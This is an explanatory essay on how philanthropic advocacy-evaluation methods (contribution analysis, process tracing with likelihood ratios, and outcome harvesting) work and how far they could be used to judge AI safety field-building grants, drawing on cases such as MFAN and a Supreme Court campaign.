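# Advocacy evaluation methods from philanthropy and their use in judging AI safety field-building

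## Why advocacy and field-building are hard to evaluate

Advocacy evaluation is the practice of judging whether an organised attempt to change policy, corporate behaviour or public opinion has had an effect. It developed largely around charitable foundations, which fund such attempts and rarely see a clear result before a grant ends. Foundations have the same difficulty when they fund field-building, which means increasing the number of people and institutions working on a problem. Funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, also face this difficulty. They support fellowships, courses and research groups in the hope that a larger field will make a catastrophe less likely.

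### The basic terms

A small case can illustrate the vocabulary. Suppose that parents at a school want the town council to build a pedestrian crossing.

Advocacy is organised effort to change what policymakers, companies or the public decide or believe, such as the parents' petition to the council. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014), in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, define it about as broadly, as an intervention meant to bring about change through persuasion, which includes quiet advice to an official as well as a public campaign. Field-building is work meant to increase the people, skills, institutions and connections devoted to a problem. A charity does this when it pays ten young engineers to train in road safety, whereas the engineer who designs the crossing is working on the problem itself.

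Now suppose the council builds the crossing. Attribution is the claim that one programme caused a given share of a result, for instance that the petition accounts for half of the council's decision. Contribution is the weaker claim that the programme was one of several causes that together produced the result, for instance that the petition led to the crossing alongside a newspaper story and a budget surplus. Both depend on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. If the council's engineers had already put the crossing into next year's plan, the petition got it built at most a few months sooner.

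A theory of change is a written account of the steps by which planners expect an activity to lead to a goal, and of the assumptions behind those steps. The parents petitioning for a road crossing expect their signatures to lead to a place on the council's agenda, then a vote, a crossing and fewer injuries. They assume that drivers will stop. A milestone, also called an interim outcome, is a result that should appear before the goal, such as the place on the agenda.

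### Why trials, benchmarks and best practices fail

Foundations have good tools for judging services such as clinics, food banks and job training. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation policy director, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that these tools are "almost wholly unhelpful" for advocacy. The tools include randomised trials, which compare people who received a service with similar people who did not. Managers also use benchmarks to track progress against a set level of output, such as meals served per day, and best practices to apply a technique from a successful programme to a new one. Teles and Schmitt illustrated the difficulty of evaluating advocacy with two American campaigns.

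The campaign for health care reform lasted decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Advocates encouraged television producers to include stories about people without insurance, paid for research, and used foundation-supported roundtables to engage small-business groups that could have blocked a bill. By 2007 they had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots pressure on key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. The campaign for cap-and-trade, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit, was similar. It ran for more than a decade and united well-funded environmental groups behind a single strategy. It also had support from large businesses and from a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but its bill never reached the Senate floor.

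An evaluator who graded these campaigns by their results would pass one and fail the other. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, but they acknowledge that the health campaigners may have been more skilful. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since the campaigns faced different opponents over different issues and neither can be rerun.

In *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities*, Guthrie, Louie and colleagues (2005) point out that advocacy lacks the comparison group a trial would provide, so neither funder nor grantee can observe how a campaign would have gone without a particular organisation or grant. Even when an evaluator interviews everyone involved, they rarely agree on why things turned out as they did. The number of participants makes it harder still to assign credit. Teles and Schmitt trace the health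 care law partly to academic work on costs at Dartmouth College and partly to general political organising that had no direct connection with health. Because US law restricts the funding of lobbying, a foundation often pays for the research or public education in a campaign while other donors pay for the lobbying, and it makes little sense to evaluate the foundation's share alone.

Tsui and colleagues describe one exception, the Community Trials Project in the United States, in which researchers compared alcohol-related road accidents in areas where campaigners did and did not use the media to press their case. Experimenters have also compared different designs of policy brief. Such studies need a stable setting, consistent tactics and results that appear fairly soon, so they are better suited to testing a single tactic than to judging a national campaign.

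Tsui and colleagues also think that an evaluator can sometimes credit a result to one organisation in a niche area with few actors, if the counterfactual is knowable. In a small expert field, however, independent evidence may be scarce. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, found that a small core of actors leaves an evaluator with few independent witnesses, often people who have moved between advocacy groups, government and funders. Much of the persuasion happens in unrecorded private conversations. Either party may overstate or understate what a conversation achieved, so the evaluator cannot tell which way the testimony is biased.

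Benchmarks fail mostly because political issues can lie dormant for decades and then move within months. Teles and Schmitt give the example of "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the US military, which Congress repealed in 2010 after years of persuasion and litigation. A funder looking for steady annual progress would have seen little for most of that time. Visible progress can also mislead, because a modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and an early victory may rouse the other side.

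Simple counts of activity can also mislead evaluators. Julia Coffman's *What's Different About Evaluating Advocacy and Policy Change* (2007) gives the example of emails to Congress, which was then receiving an estimated 200 million messages from constituents a year, or more than 1,000 a day for each member. Some offices had responded with barriers that blocked automated messages, so a campaign could report a large number of emails that no one had read.

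Best practices are useful only if what worked once will work again, and in politics someone is usually trying to prevent that. Flooding Congress with telephone calls was an effective sign of public support until every group did it. Lawsuits by public-interest lawyers were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s, but then their targets organised and learned to fight back. Political conditions also change. Teles and Schmitt note that the bipartisan methods behind the Tax Reform Act of 1986 belonged to a Congress with weak parties and would be of little use in a polarised one.

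Advocacy is also hard to evaluate because many political results are all-or-nothing. A campaign whose bill fails by one vote may have achieved a good deal, but the law stays the same as if the bill had never had a chance. Coffman's example is the Million Mom March of 2000, which brought as many as 750,000 people to Washington to protest against weak gun laws. The laws did not change right away, but the march led to a network of 75 local chapters that continued lobbying. She advises evaluators to treat such interim outcomes as results in their own right.

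That advice keeps evaluators from judging good work a failure because of bad luck, but it also makes it easier to judge poor work a success. An evaluator who can choose afterward whether to count the law, the coalition, the new volunteers or the press coverage will nearly always find something that went well.

### The methods that foundations developed

British development organisations and donors began looking for better ways to evaluate advocacy in the mid-1990s. In the United States, this work accelerated a decade later, when the California Endowment, a large health funder, commissioned the paper by Guthrie and colleagues. Guthrie's team interviewed 20 evaluation experts and concluded that no method was widely used and that practitioners, working project by project, hardly spoke to one another. They recommended that funders assess contribution instead of attribution, and that funder and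 grantee agree on milestones before the work begins.

Advocacy evaluation quickly became a profession after that. The American Evaluation Association's annual conference had one session on advocacy in 2005, according to the Innovation Network, a group that evaluates advocacy. Members of the association launched an interest group on advocacy and policy change in 2007, and the 2009 conference programme had fourteen sessions on advocacy. The 2014 review by Tsui and colleagues, which the Gates Foundation commissioned from the Overseas Development Institute (ODI) in London, covered about twenty methods and tools.

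Four approaches are the most relevant to field-building:

- Contribution analysis sets out a causal story of how a programme led to a result and tests it against the evidence and against rival explanations.
- Outcome harvesting starts from changes that have already happened and works backwards to ask whether the programme helped to bring them about.
- Theory-of-change milestones let a funder check whether the steps that should come before the goal have appeared.
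- Expert panels, and the grantmaker's own trained judgment, which Teles and Schmitt prefer to any formal method, rest on the opinion of people who know the field well.

Outcome harvesting and contribution analysis are still in use. Cabaj's 2024 toolkit for a Canadian foundation, *Evaluating Advocacy for Developing, Adopting and Implementing Public Policy*, lists both.

### When a field grows and its problem does not shrink

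Field-building adds a difficulty that a campaign for a single law does not have. Jewlya Lynn explains in *Assessing and Evaluating Change in Advocacy Fields* that the funder wants to know how a whole system of organisations and relationships has changed, and that such systems change for many reasons that are hard to see. Even a clear answer about the field would not show whether the problem it works on has got any smaller.

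In a recent case from education, a field grew substantially but students' test scores did not improve. Between 2011 and 2023, the Heising-Simons Foundation spent $107 million on building a field of research and practice around mathematics for young children. The number of articles on the subject in leading early-childhood journals rose from 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 from 2018 to 2022, according to *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026). National mathematics scores for fourth-graders (about age ten) were flat from 2011 to 2019 and fell sharply by 2022.

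The Heising-Simons Foundation's *Early Math* (2024), written by consultants, says the foundation was undoubtedly a catalyst for the field's growth. It describes test scores as a lagging indicator that misses much of what matters in early learning. In the consultants' survey of grantees, 69 per cent thought children were now more likely to meet meaningful mathematics in early learning settings.

Much of this is reasonable. About $8 million a year could hardly change a national average, and the pandemic disrupted schooling. People in the field thought that its main networks would probably not exist without the foundation, which is decent evidence that the foundation affected the field. The evidence that it affected children is much weaker, because it relies on the opinions of people whom the foundation pays, and the one independent measure of learning showed disappointing results that did not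 lower the overall verdict.

AI safety funders have no equivalent of a test score by which to judge their grants, because the harm that worries them most, a catastrophe from AI systems that people can no longer control, may happen once or never. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed grants in this area, wrote in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that it could be hard to know whether researchers have reduced the risk at all. Suppose, for illustration, that successful safety work halves the chance of a catastrophe over some period, from 10 per cent to 5. The chance of no catastrophe is then 95 per cent if the work succeeded and 90 per cent if it did nothing. An observer who began with even odds on success and then saw no catastrophe should raise their estimate only to about 51 per cent (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.90). Even a large success would therefore be very hard to detect from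 the final outcome. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to help anyone choose a grant.

Evaluators can count lesser failures of AI systems. But the count also rises with the number of systems in use and how capable they are, so it is a poor measure of what safety researchers have achieved.

The research that field-building is meant to produce is also hard to evaluate. According to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the only feedback a safety project gets by default is how well other people receive the finished paper. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this distorts the whole field. He says a researcher's effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure, while progress on some problem is easy to see, so money and status go to people who make visible progress whether or not it is valuable.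 His argument is a model of incentives and does not show that most current research is useless. But if he is even partly right, the number of researchers and papers could grow without reducing risk.

Verdicts based on such counts risk being self-confirming, meaning that the method would probably have produced a favourable verdict whether or not the work had succeeded. Suppose the parents who wanted the crossing ask their own members whether the petition made the difference. Most will say yes, and they would have said yes even if the council had planned the crossing all along. The survey therefore gives no reason to think the petition was decisive, though it may have been.

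An evaluator can test any method by asking whether it would have given the same verdict if the work had made no difference. This test also identifies methods that are too harsh. Guthrie and colleagues warn against judging a one-year grant by whether policy changed, because policy rarely changes within a year, and a standard that nearly every grant fails cannot be used to distinguish good work from bad. For field-building, an evaluator has to apply the test separately to each link in the theory of change. A method may be able to show that a fellowship changed nobody's career, but not that its graduates' research had no effect on the risk from AI.

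## Contribution analysis: testing a causal story against its rivals

Contribution analysis tests a causal story of how a programme led to a result against the evidence and rival explanations. John Mayne, an evaluation practitioner, introduced the idea in 1999. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), he at first wanted only to help managers tell a credible "performance story" with monitoring data they already had. He later developed the method into an alternative to randomised trials for complex programmes and set it out in a four-page brief, *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008).

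*Contribution analysis*, a guide from TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, lists four conditions under which Mayne thought an evaluator could infer that a programme contributed to a result. The programme must have a reasoned theory of change, its staff must have carried out the planned activities, and the expected chain of results must have occurred. The evaluator must also have assessed the other influences on the result and either ruled them out or acknowledged their share.

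A programme that made no difference can easily meet the first three conditions. A fellowship could have a sensible plan, run as intended and produce graduates who take jobs in the field, as the plan predicted, even if every graduate would have taken the same job without it. The evaluator can discover this only by examining other influences, so a contribution analysis is about as good as the search for rival explanations.

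### The six steps, and a seventh

Kane, Levine and two colleagues adapted Mayne's six steps to advocacy in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, a brief for the Center for Evaluation Innovation, a US group that works with foundations. They also included a seventh step, on using the findings, which evaluators of public services had proposed in 2012.

The parents' petition for a pedestrian crossing can illustrate each step. Suppose a road-safety foundation paid for the petition, the council has since built the crossing, and the foundation wants to know whether the petition helped.

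1. Set out the question. The foundation starts with a result that has already happened and a wish to know what caused it. The evaluator helps to narrow this to something specific, such as whether the petition helped to put the crossing on the council's agenda in the spring. They agree on how sure the foundation needs to be and what evidence would convince it. They also consider whether so small a campaign could plausibly have had such an effect, and if not, they may stop there.
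2. Write the theory of change and list its rivals. Working from the parents' own account, the evaluator sets out the chain from signatures to agenda to vote, and notes what has to be true for each link to hold. Mayne distinguished results that a programme controls (the number of signatures) from those it influences directly (whether councillors read the petition) or only indirectly (the vote). The evaluator finishes with a chain that evidence could contradict and a list of other possible causes, such as the newspaper story, the budget surplus and the engineers' existing plan.
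3. Gather the evidence that already exists. The evaluator collects council minutes, press reports, earlier research on petitions and the recollections of people close to the campaign. Some evaluators enter each item in a table, noting which link it concerns, whether it confirms or refutes that link, and how strong it is.
4. Assemble a draft story and criticise it. The evaluator writes a first account of how the crossing came about, including the rival explanations, and marks the links where evidence is thin. Nearly all the information so far comes from documents and from the parents themselves. The product is a provisional claim with a list of its weak points.
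5. Seek more evidence where the story is weakest. The evaluator now tries to interview councillors and officials, after considering whether an interview might harm the campaign. Levine, in *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Causal Relationships in Advocacy and Policy Change*, suggests asking such people how the change came about before naming the organisation under evaluation. A councillor who brings up the petition unprompted gives better evidence than one who merely agrees that it helped.
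6. Revise the story. The evaluator rewrites the account in light of the new evidence, presents the case for and against it, and cuts details that no longer matter. If the claim is still weak, the evaluator returns to step 4.
7. Use the findings. The parents and the foundation discuss what the final account implies for their next campaign.

Evaluators seldom complete all of these steps. *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws on five advocacy evaluations by the consultancy Itad. Hopkins reports that her teams had never taken the steps in order or been able to complete them all fully. When they asked an audience at a 2019 evaluation conference whether anyone else had, nobody raised a hand. One of the five evaluations, of a policy change in Germany, coincided with long coalition talks after an election. The team could not interview a member of parliament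 to verify its findings, and had to soften some of them.

Taking the steps out of order probably does little harm. Skimping on step 5 is more serious, because that is when the evaluator hears from people outside the campaign. Hopkins found it easy to leave too little time and money for this step.

### Questions the method cannot answer

Hopkins advises against using contribution analysis to calculate a return on investment or to establish attribution. Both require a figure for the programme's share of the result, which the method does not normally produce. It is also unsuitable for very broad questions, such as what influence a funder's whole portfolio has had, because an evaluator with a year to work can trace only a few specific results.

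Funders still often ask how much an intervention contributed. Nielsen and Lemire describe how Mayne and other practitioners tried to persuade funders to rephrase the question. They also describe Mayne's later work with colleagues on scores that rank the importance of different causes. Mayne and these colleagues thought evaluators could estimate the size of a contribution in some cases.

There is a less obvious limit in what Mayne meant by a cause. Toward the end of his career he relied on a definition from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The petition would be a cause in this sense if:

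- it could not have got the crossing built alone;
- together with the newspaper story and the budget surplus, it was enough;
- the story and the surplus would not have been enough without it; and
- some other combination of events, such as a fatal accident and a lawsuit, could also have led to a crossing.

The petition would count as a cause in this sense even if the engineers' plan would have produced the same crossing a few months later. A funder choosing between grants needs to know how much would have happened anyway, which a finding of contribution does not establish.

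### A coalition for foreign-aid reform

One example in the American evaluators' brief is the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that campaigns to reform US foreign aid. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, one of its funders, commissioned an evaluation of MFAN's work from 2008 to 2016. RK Evaluation & Strategies, one of the firms involved, explains in *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* that the three-person team worked closely with MFAN and applied contribution analysis to four federal policy outcomes.

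The outcomes were a presidential directive on global development, a law on the transparency and evaluation of aid, a government initiative to send more money directly to local organisations, and a bill to rewrite the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Congress never passed the bill, but including it was sensible because an evaluator who studies only successes cannot tell whether the same activities also occur in campaigns that fail.

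President Obama signed the directive, the first of its kind, in 2010. In a 2018 talk on the brief, Kane and Levine divided the claim about MFAN's role into three questions: how far, and in what way, MFAN contributed to the decision to issue the directive, to its content, and to the main changes that followed. This division is useful because each question has different rival explanations. For example, a new administration might have issued some directive on development whatever MFAN did, but MFAN's members could still have influenced its content.

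The evaluators relied on extensive surveys and interviews, and Ingran, San Martin and Veillette (2017) summarised their findings for the network in *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy*. The evaluators mainly found that MFAN's advocacy had helped bring the principles of aid reform into mainstream policy debate. They also concluded that members had achieved more together than they would have alone, that the focus on effectiveness had united a divided aid community, and that work with Congress had built bipartisan support and put reform language into many bills. They noted some missed opportunities, particularly over congressional and presidential mandates that make aid less flexible.

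These conclusions are broader than the questions about the directive. The members could have achieved more together than alone even if the president would have signed the same text without them. MFAN's summary also mentions no rival explanation for any of the four outcomes, so readers can't tell which alternatives, if any, the evaluators considered.

### Eliminating rivals at the Supreme Court

Michael Patton, an American evaluator, centred a study for the Atlantic Philanthropies on rival explanations. Several foundations had committed more than $2 million to a nine-month campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision, and Atlantic's staff and board wanted to know whether the campaign had made any difference.

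Patton's *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (2008) does not name its case, but the description fits the campaign against the juvenile death penalty, which the US Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional by five votes to four in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). Participants quoted in the Juvenile Law Center's *Roper v. Simmons Ten Years Later* recall a large coalition that organised nationally and in the states between 2000 and 2004, much like the one Patton describes.

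Patton used the general elimination method, which he took from the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven. The evaluator begins with a known effect (here the Court's decision) and a known intervention (the campaign), and looks for connections between them. The evaluator then discards rival explanations that the evidence contradicts, until the most compelling one remains. Patton compares this to how detectives link a criminal to several crimes by a distinctive way of operating. The method works well when a programme has effects that few other causes would produce.

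The team interviewed 45 people, including the attorneys who argued each side before the Court. They also studied hundreds of documents, among them legal briefs, the Court's opinions, media coverage, confidential campaign files and more than 20 scholarly works about the Court. Patton concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly to the Court's decision".

Interviewing the opposing side's attorney is better practice than relying on allies. But Supreme Court justices deliberate in private, and Patton accepted that until they or their clerks speak openly, "we are left to speculate" about what influenced them. If five justices had made up their minds before the campaign began, the campaigners would still have filed the same briefs, collected the same press clippings and organised in the same states, and most interviewees would have had much the same memories. There is therefore good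 evidence on whether the campaign was well run, but much weaker evidence on whether it changed a vote. If the case was *Roper*, a single vote would have reversed the result, so the campaign could have been decisive, but the narrow margin does not make that likely.

Outsiders could not examine the reasoning more closely because the report was confidential. The campaign had deliberately kept a low profile, and the activists feared that publicity would rouse opposition to the ruling or to their later work. The group agreed to circulate only paper copies. Patton wrote that in nearly 40 years of practice he had never seen people involved in a well-documented success ask an evaluator not to tell the story. Readers of his paper had to trust that the team had considered the right rival explanations and had good grounds for dismissing them.

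### Process tracing and the weight of evidence

Forty-five interviews may be worth less than one document, but Mayne's steps do not include a rule for deciding when that is so. In a 2014 paper with Barbara Befani, he later acknowledged that contribution analysis did not specify what types of evidence to use or how strong each type was. The two proposed combining it with process tracing.

Process tracing reconstructs in detail how one event led to another. Evaluators break the theory of change into a few key episodes (Beach and Raimondo, 2025, *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*). For each episode, they write down who did what and why that action would have led someone else to respond. Then they work out what evidence the episode should have left if it happened that way, and look for it.

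Beach and Raimondo illustrate this with an evaluation of the World Bank's influence on policy in an unnamed middle-income country. The Bank had produced a major report on the country's problems, and the government later adopted a reform policy. The evaluators built a timeline of protests, speeches, official decisions and publications, and formed the working hypothesis that ideas in the Bank's report had helped to shape the reforms. However, a local think tank had reached similar conclusions. The government's policy might have resembled the Bank's report even if no official had read it, so comparing the two texts would have proved little.

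Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that finding it would be surprising if the claim were false. Evaluators can express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not help test the claim, however much of it there is. The UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) use a related idea, treating the uniqueness of the connection between a programme and its outcome as a good proxy for the strength of the causal link.

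The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave names to the most useful kinds of test:

- In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for something that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. Failing to find it is very damaging to the claim, but finding it lends only modest support.
- In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for something that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it does only modest damage.
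- A doubly decisive test combines both properties, so either result nearly settles the matter. Such evidence is rare.

Suppose a foundation paid a policy institute to write model wording for a new regulation. The institute sent its wording to a ministry, which later issued a similar rule. Before looking at any evidence, the evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the grant affected the rule.

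The evaluator then searches the ministry's files for a dated draft that contains the institute's wording and matches the final text. Suppose the chance of finding one is 40 per cent if the grant mattered and 5 per cent if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.05, which is 8. A 30 per cent probability that the grant mattered equals odds of 3 to 7. Finding the draft multiplies those odds by 8, giving 24 to 7, or a probability of about 77 per cent.

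The table gives the same calculation for several findings, each taken alone and starting from 30 per cent.

| Finding | Chance of this if the grant mattered | Chance of this if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the grant mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute claims credit | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| The institute does not claim credit | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| The files contain a matching draft | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
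| A search finds no matching draft | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| The wording reached the ministry before officials wrote the rule | 99% | 50% | 2 | 46% |
| The wording arrived only afterwards | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | under 1% |

The institute's own claim barely changes the estimate, because most grantees, even honest ones, would claim some credit either way. The draft is a smoking gun, meaning that it strongly supports the institute's influence, though its absence wouldn't have ruled that influence out. The timing of the wording is a hoop test, because wording that arrived too late would rule out the influence, but wording that arrived in time wouldn't prove it.

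Weak evidence can also mislead when it accumulates. If the evaluator interviewed five of the institute's allies and treated each endorsement as independent evidence with the same ratio of 1.2, the estimate would rise from 30 to about 50 per cent. But allies who attended the same meetings and heard the same account are not independent, so their five endorsements may be worth little more than one.

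A failed search is also evidence. On these numbers the evaluator has only a 15.5 per cent chance of finding the draft, so the search will usually lower the estimate, from 30 to 21 per cent. An evaluator who reports the drafts they find but not the failed searches will, on average, overstate the influence of grants. One practical way to detect a self-confirming judgment is to check whether any of the evidence the evaluator planned to collect could have lowered the estimate. If none could, that evidence should not have raised the estimate either.

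A serious problem with this method is that the evaluator invents the percentages, and the answer depends on them. If several groups had sent the ministry similar wording, the chance of finding a matching draft when the grant had made no difference might be 20 per cent instead of 5, and finding one would raise the estimate only to 46 per cent. But an evaluator who simply calls the draft "strong evidence" is making the same guess without stating it. Writing down the numbers before the search at least lets a critic dispute them, and makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was convincing.

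Befani and Mayne proposed using these tests at step 5. The evaluator applies a hoop test and then a smoking-gun test to the programme's claimed effect, and does the same for causes outside the programme. Testing the rivals is important because a campaign can pass a hoop test that three other explanations would also pass. Only an evaluator with good evidence on all the relevant causes should try a doubly decisive test of the whole theory.

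### How the evaluator's choices affect the verdict

An evaluator can follow every step and still reach the conclusion everyone expected. The first difficulty is that the evaluator starts with a favoured story, usually built from the advocates' own account, and treats everything collected later as evidence for or against it. Hopkins considers confirmation bias a particular concern here. She writes that by step 5, evaluators and clients may be tired and drawn towards the claims in the first draft.

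The evaluator also chooses which rival explanations to test. In Hopkins's experience, evaluators rarely have the resources to investigate more than a handful in any depth. Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, who applied the method to several European Union policies, likewise said they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. An evaluator who dismisses two weak rivals makes the favoured story look better without testing it much.

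Finally, the evaluator decides when there is enough evidence. INTRAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2017) describes the aim as a narrative that a reasonable person would probably accept, not conclusive proof. That is a low standard for advocacy, because campaigners plan their work around a plausible story from the start. Hopkins suggests setting the threshold for each finding partly by how important that part of the story is to the client, and sharing early results so that the team can follow leads that interest the client and drop others. This helps a team with little time, but the dropped leads may include the best rival explanation.

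Practitioners disagree about whether contribution analysis should test a theory. The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, published in 2026, describes steps for both building and testing theory. But in an accompanying article, World Bank evaluators explain that they do not treat the initial theory as a hypothesis to test. They move back and forth between theory and evidence until the theory explains what happened. This lets them learn from the evidence, which is useful because a first theory is often wrong. But a theory revised to fit the interviews will fit them whether or not it is true, so testing it requires evidence that played no part in the revision.

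Defenders reply that these faults lie in how people use the method, not in the method itself. Lynn (2021), in *Strengthening the Philanthropic Evaluation Field*, points out that evaluators can use contribution analysis and process tracing to look explicitly for evidence against a funder's strategy, and often do. Kane and Levine regard the search for alternative explanations as a protection against confirmation bias. For workshops, Hopkins suggests making one team member responsible for challenging colleagues' biased claims, and rotating the role. Defenders can also point out that the usual alternative in advocacy is an unstructured judgment with no list of rival explanations.

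At least one good example supports them. Delahais and Toulemonde evaluated two European Commission programmes that paid non-governmental organisations to run debates among citizens about the future of the EU. They carried out 21 case studies and tried to balance evidence for and against each intended effect. Most participants were enthusiastic, and an evaluator who had only surveyed them might have reported a success. But Delahais and Toulemonde found that the programmes had started no debate beyond their small audience, received no mass media coverage and had not influenced public opinion.

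According to TASO's account of the case, the programme managers strongly challenged the draft report because it was so negative, and the evaluators had to find more evidence for several findings or reword them. Such a challenge can improve a report. But managers have little reason to challenge a flattering draft as strongly, so unfavourable findings may have to meet a higher standard than favourable ones.

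The defenders are right that the method allows for a negative verdict, but nothing in it ensures that an evaluator seriously tries to reach one. Nielsen and Lemire cite a warning that some evaluations are contribution analysis "in name but not in practice", and propose standards under which evaluators would identify the most important rival explanations and justify their choice of which causal links to test. The World Bank's evaluators found that their own group had underused the method or applied it inconsistently. A funder should therefore give little weight to the label and more to which rival explanations the evaluator listed before the fieldwork, what evidence would have counted against the programme, and which searches found nothing.

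### Use by AI safety funders

Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis. The applications they list include forestry, public health, business coaching and US policy advocacy, but not AI safety. This omission is weak evidence that AI safety funders haven't used the method, because the review concentrated on evaluation journals and Mayne's own writings. A funder would be more likely to publish such an evaluation on its website or keep it private.

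Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest funder of AI safety field-building, now supports MFAN, an organisation that has been through a contribution analysis. MFAN announced the new funding in its *Press Room* in October 2025. The money is for advocacy on foreign aid and has no connection with AI.

The method would suit some AI safety grants much better than others. A grant to write proposed wording for a particular AI law resembles the hypothetical ministry example, because it involves a dated text, a limited number of officials and a decision on a known day. An evaluator could look for a draft that matches the grantee's wording and ask the officials where it came from.

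A fellowship is harder to evaluate this way because its results are spread across many careers. An evaluator would probably have to sample graduates and trace each case separately. A useful hoop test would be whether the graduate was still undecided when the fellowship began, since someone who had already accepted a job in AI safety did not need the fellowship to get it. A smoking gun might be an email in which the graduate turned down a job elsewhere and gave the fellowship as the reason. The evaluator should choose the sample before knowing how the careers turned out, or the most impressive graduates will dominate it.

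Even a convincing set of cases would not show that field-building had reduced the risk from AI. Contribution analysis starts with a result that has already occurred, and an evaluator can observe a new law or a career change but not a lower chance of catastrophe.

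## Outcome harvesting: collecting changes first and tracing them back

Contribution analysis needs a result to explain, such as a presidential directive or a court ruling, but a foundation with dozens of grantees often does not know which results to look at. In outcome harvesting, the evaluator first collects changes in what people and institutions do, then works backwards from each one to ask whether the programme helped to cause it. The evaluator does not measure the changes against a plan.

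Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluation consultant, developed the method with colleagues from about 2004. Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012) set it out in *Outcome Harvesting*, a brief for the Ford Foundation. They recommend it for advocacy because campaigners can rarely predict their results and have to change their plans as they go.

In outcome harvesting, an outcome is a change in the behaviour, relationships, actions, policies or practices of a person, group or institution. Greater knowledge or concern does not count until people act differently. Passing the exam in an AI safety course is therefore not an outcome, but a student's change of career may be an outcome of the course.

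### The six steps

The evaluator and the people who will use the findings first agree on a question, how much detail each outcome needs, and which sources would be credible. In one harvest, a donor wanted to know what eight years of grants had done to make global governance more democratic.

Next, the evaluator reads progress reports, press releases and earlier evaluations, and drafts a short statement of each change and the grantee's part in it. The evaluator then sends the drafts to the grantee with queries. In one example from the Ford brief, the evaluator had drafted a statement that a grantee's report on funding for women's rights inspired a new women's fund in the United States. The evaluator asked who had created the fund, when and where, and whether the grantee had done anything more active than publish the report. Drafts may go back and forth several times, and the grantee can add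 outcomes that the documents missed.

The fourth step, substantiation, is checking a claimed result with informed people who did not make the claim. Wilson-Grau and Britt give the example of a women's rights activist whom the Iranian authorities released on bail in September 2011, after five months in prison. The Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID) had brought together organisations working for her release and helped them contact UN agencies. On a sample form, an outsider marks whether they agree, partly agree or disagree with the description of the release, and then with the description of how AWID influenced the government's decision. The evaluator uses the answers to decide whether to discount the outcome.

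It is much easier to confirm that a change happened than to confirm what caused it. Many people could confirm that the activist left prison. An ally of AWID could confirm that the conference calls took place, but could only guess whether they had any effect on Iranian officials. A tick beside "fully agree" may therefore be good evidence that the change happened but poor evidence of what caused it.

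In the fifth step, the evaluator sorts the outcomes and looks for patterns. One harvest arranged 17 changes affecting women's inheritance in an African country by year, and separated changes in policy from changes in practice. Finally, the evaluator helps the users discuss what the findings mean for their decisions. Comparing the number of outcomes per programme can mislead them. In another harvest, a gender equity programme seemed to have achieved little because the evaluator had credited each outcome to one main programme, and this one existed partly to support the others. A manager who compared only the counts might have cut it.

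### A sample outcome statement

Suppose a foundation pays for a summer fellowship that introduces university lecturers to AI safety. The table shows two invented statements about the same result.

| Part of the statement | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed | Leading universities | The computer science department of one named university |
| What changed | They take AI safety more seriously | It began to require a course on AI safety for master's students |
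| When and where | In recent years | September 2025, in Toronto |
| Why it matters | The field is growing | It is the department's first course on the subject, and about 60 students take it each year |
| How the grantee contributed | The fellowship played a key role | The lecturer who proposed the course wrote its syllabus during the 2024 fellowship, which paid her for three months |

An outsider cannot check the vague version, because it is unclear what would make it false. Two people could agree with it while thinking of different universities. An outsider could find the specific version wrong by checking the university's catalogue, which might list the course as optional or show that it began before the fellowship. The head of department might also explain that the university had already told every department to add such a course.

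Even the specific version does not show whether the lecturer would have proposed the course anyway. Wilson-Grau and Britt's sample questionnaire has a question about what the organisation did to influence the change, but none about what would have happened otherwise. They treat other people's contributions as an optional addition.

### Published harvests

Harvests can be very large. Majot, Richert and Wilson-Grau (2011), in *Outcome "Harvesting"*, evaluated the global programme of Oxfam Novib, a Dutch charity. According to the Ford brief, the €22 million programme had 38 grantees, and the evaluators documented nearly 200 outcomes from 30 of them in 400 pages. Wilson-Grau and Britt do not say whether the other eight achieved nothing or did not take part. In 2011, three evaluators harvested 653 outcomes from 61 grantees of the UN Trust Fund to End Violence Against Women.

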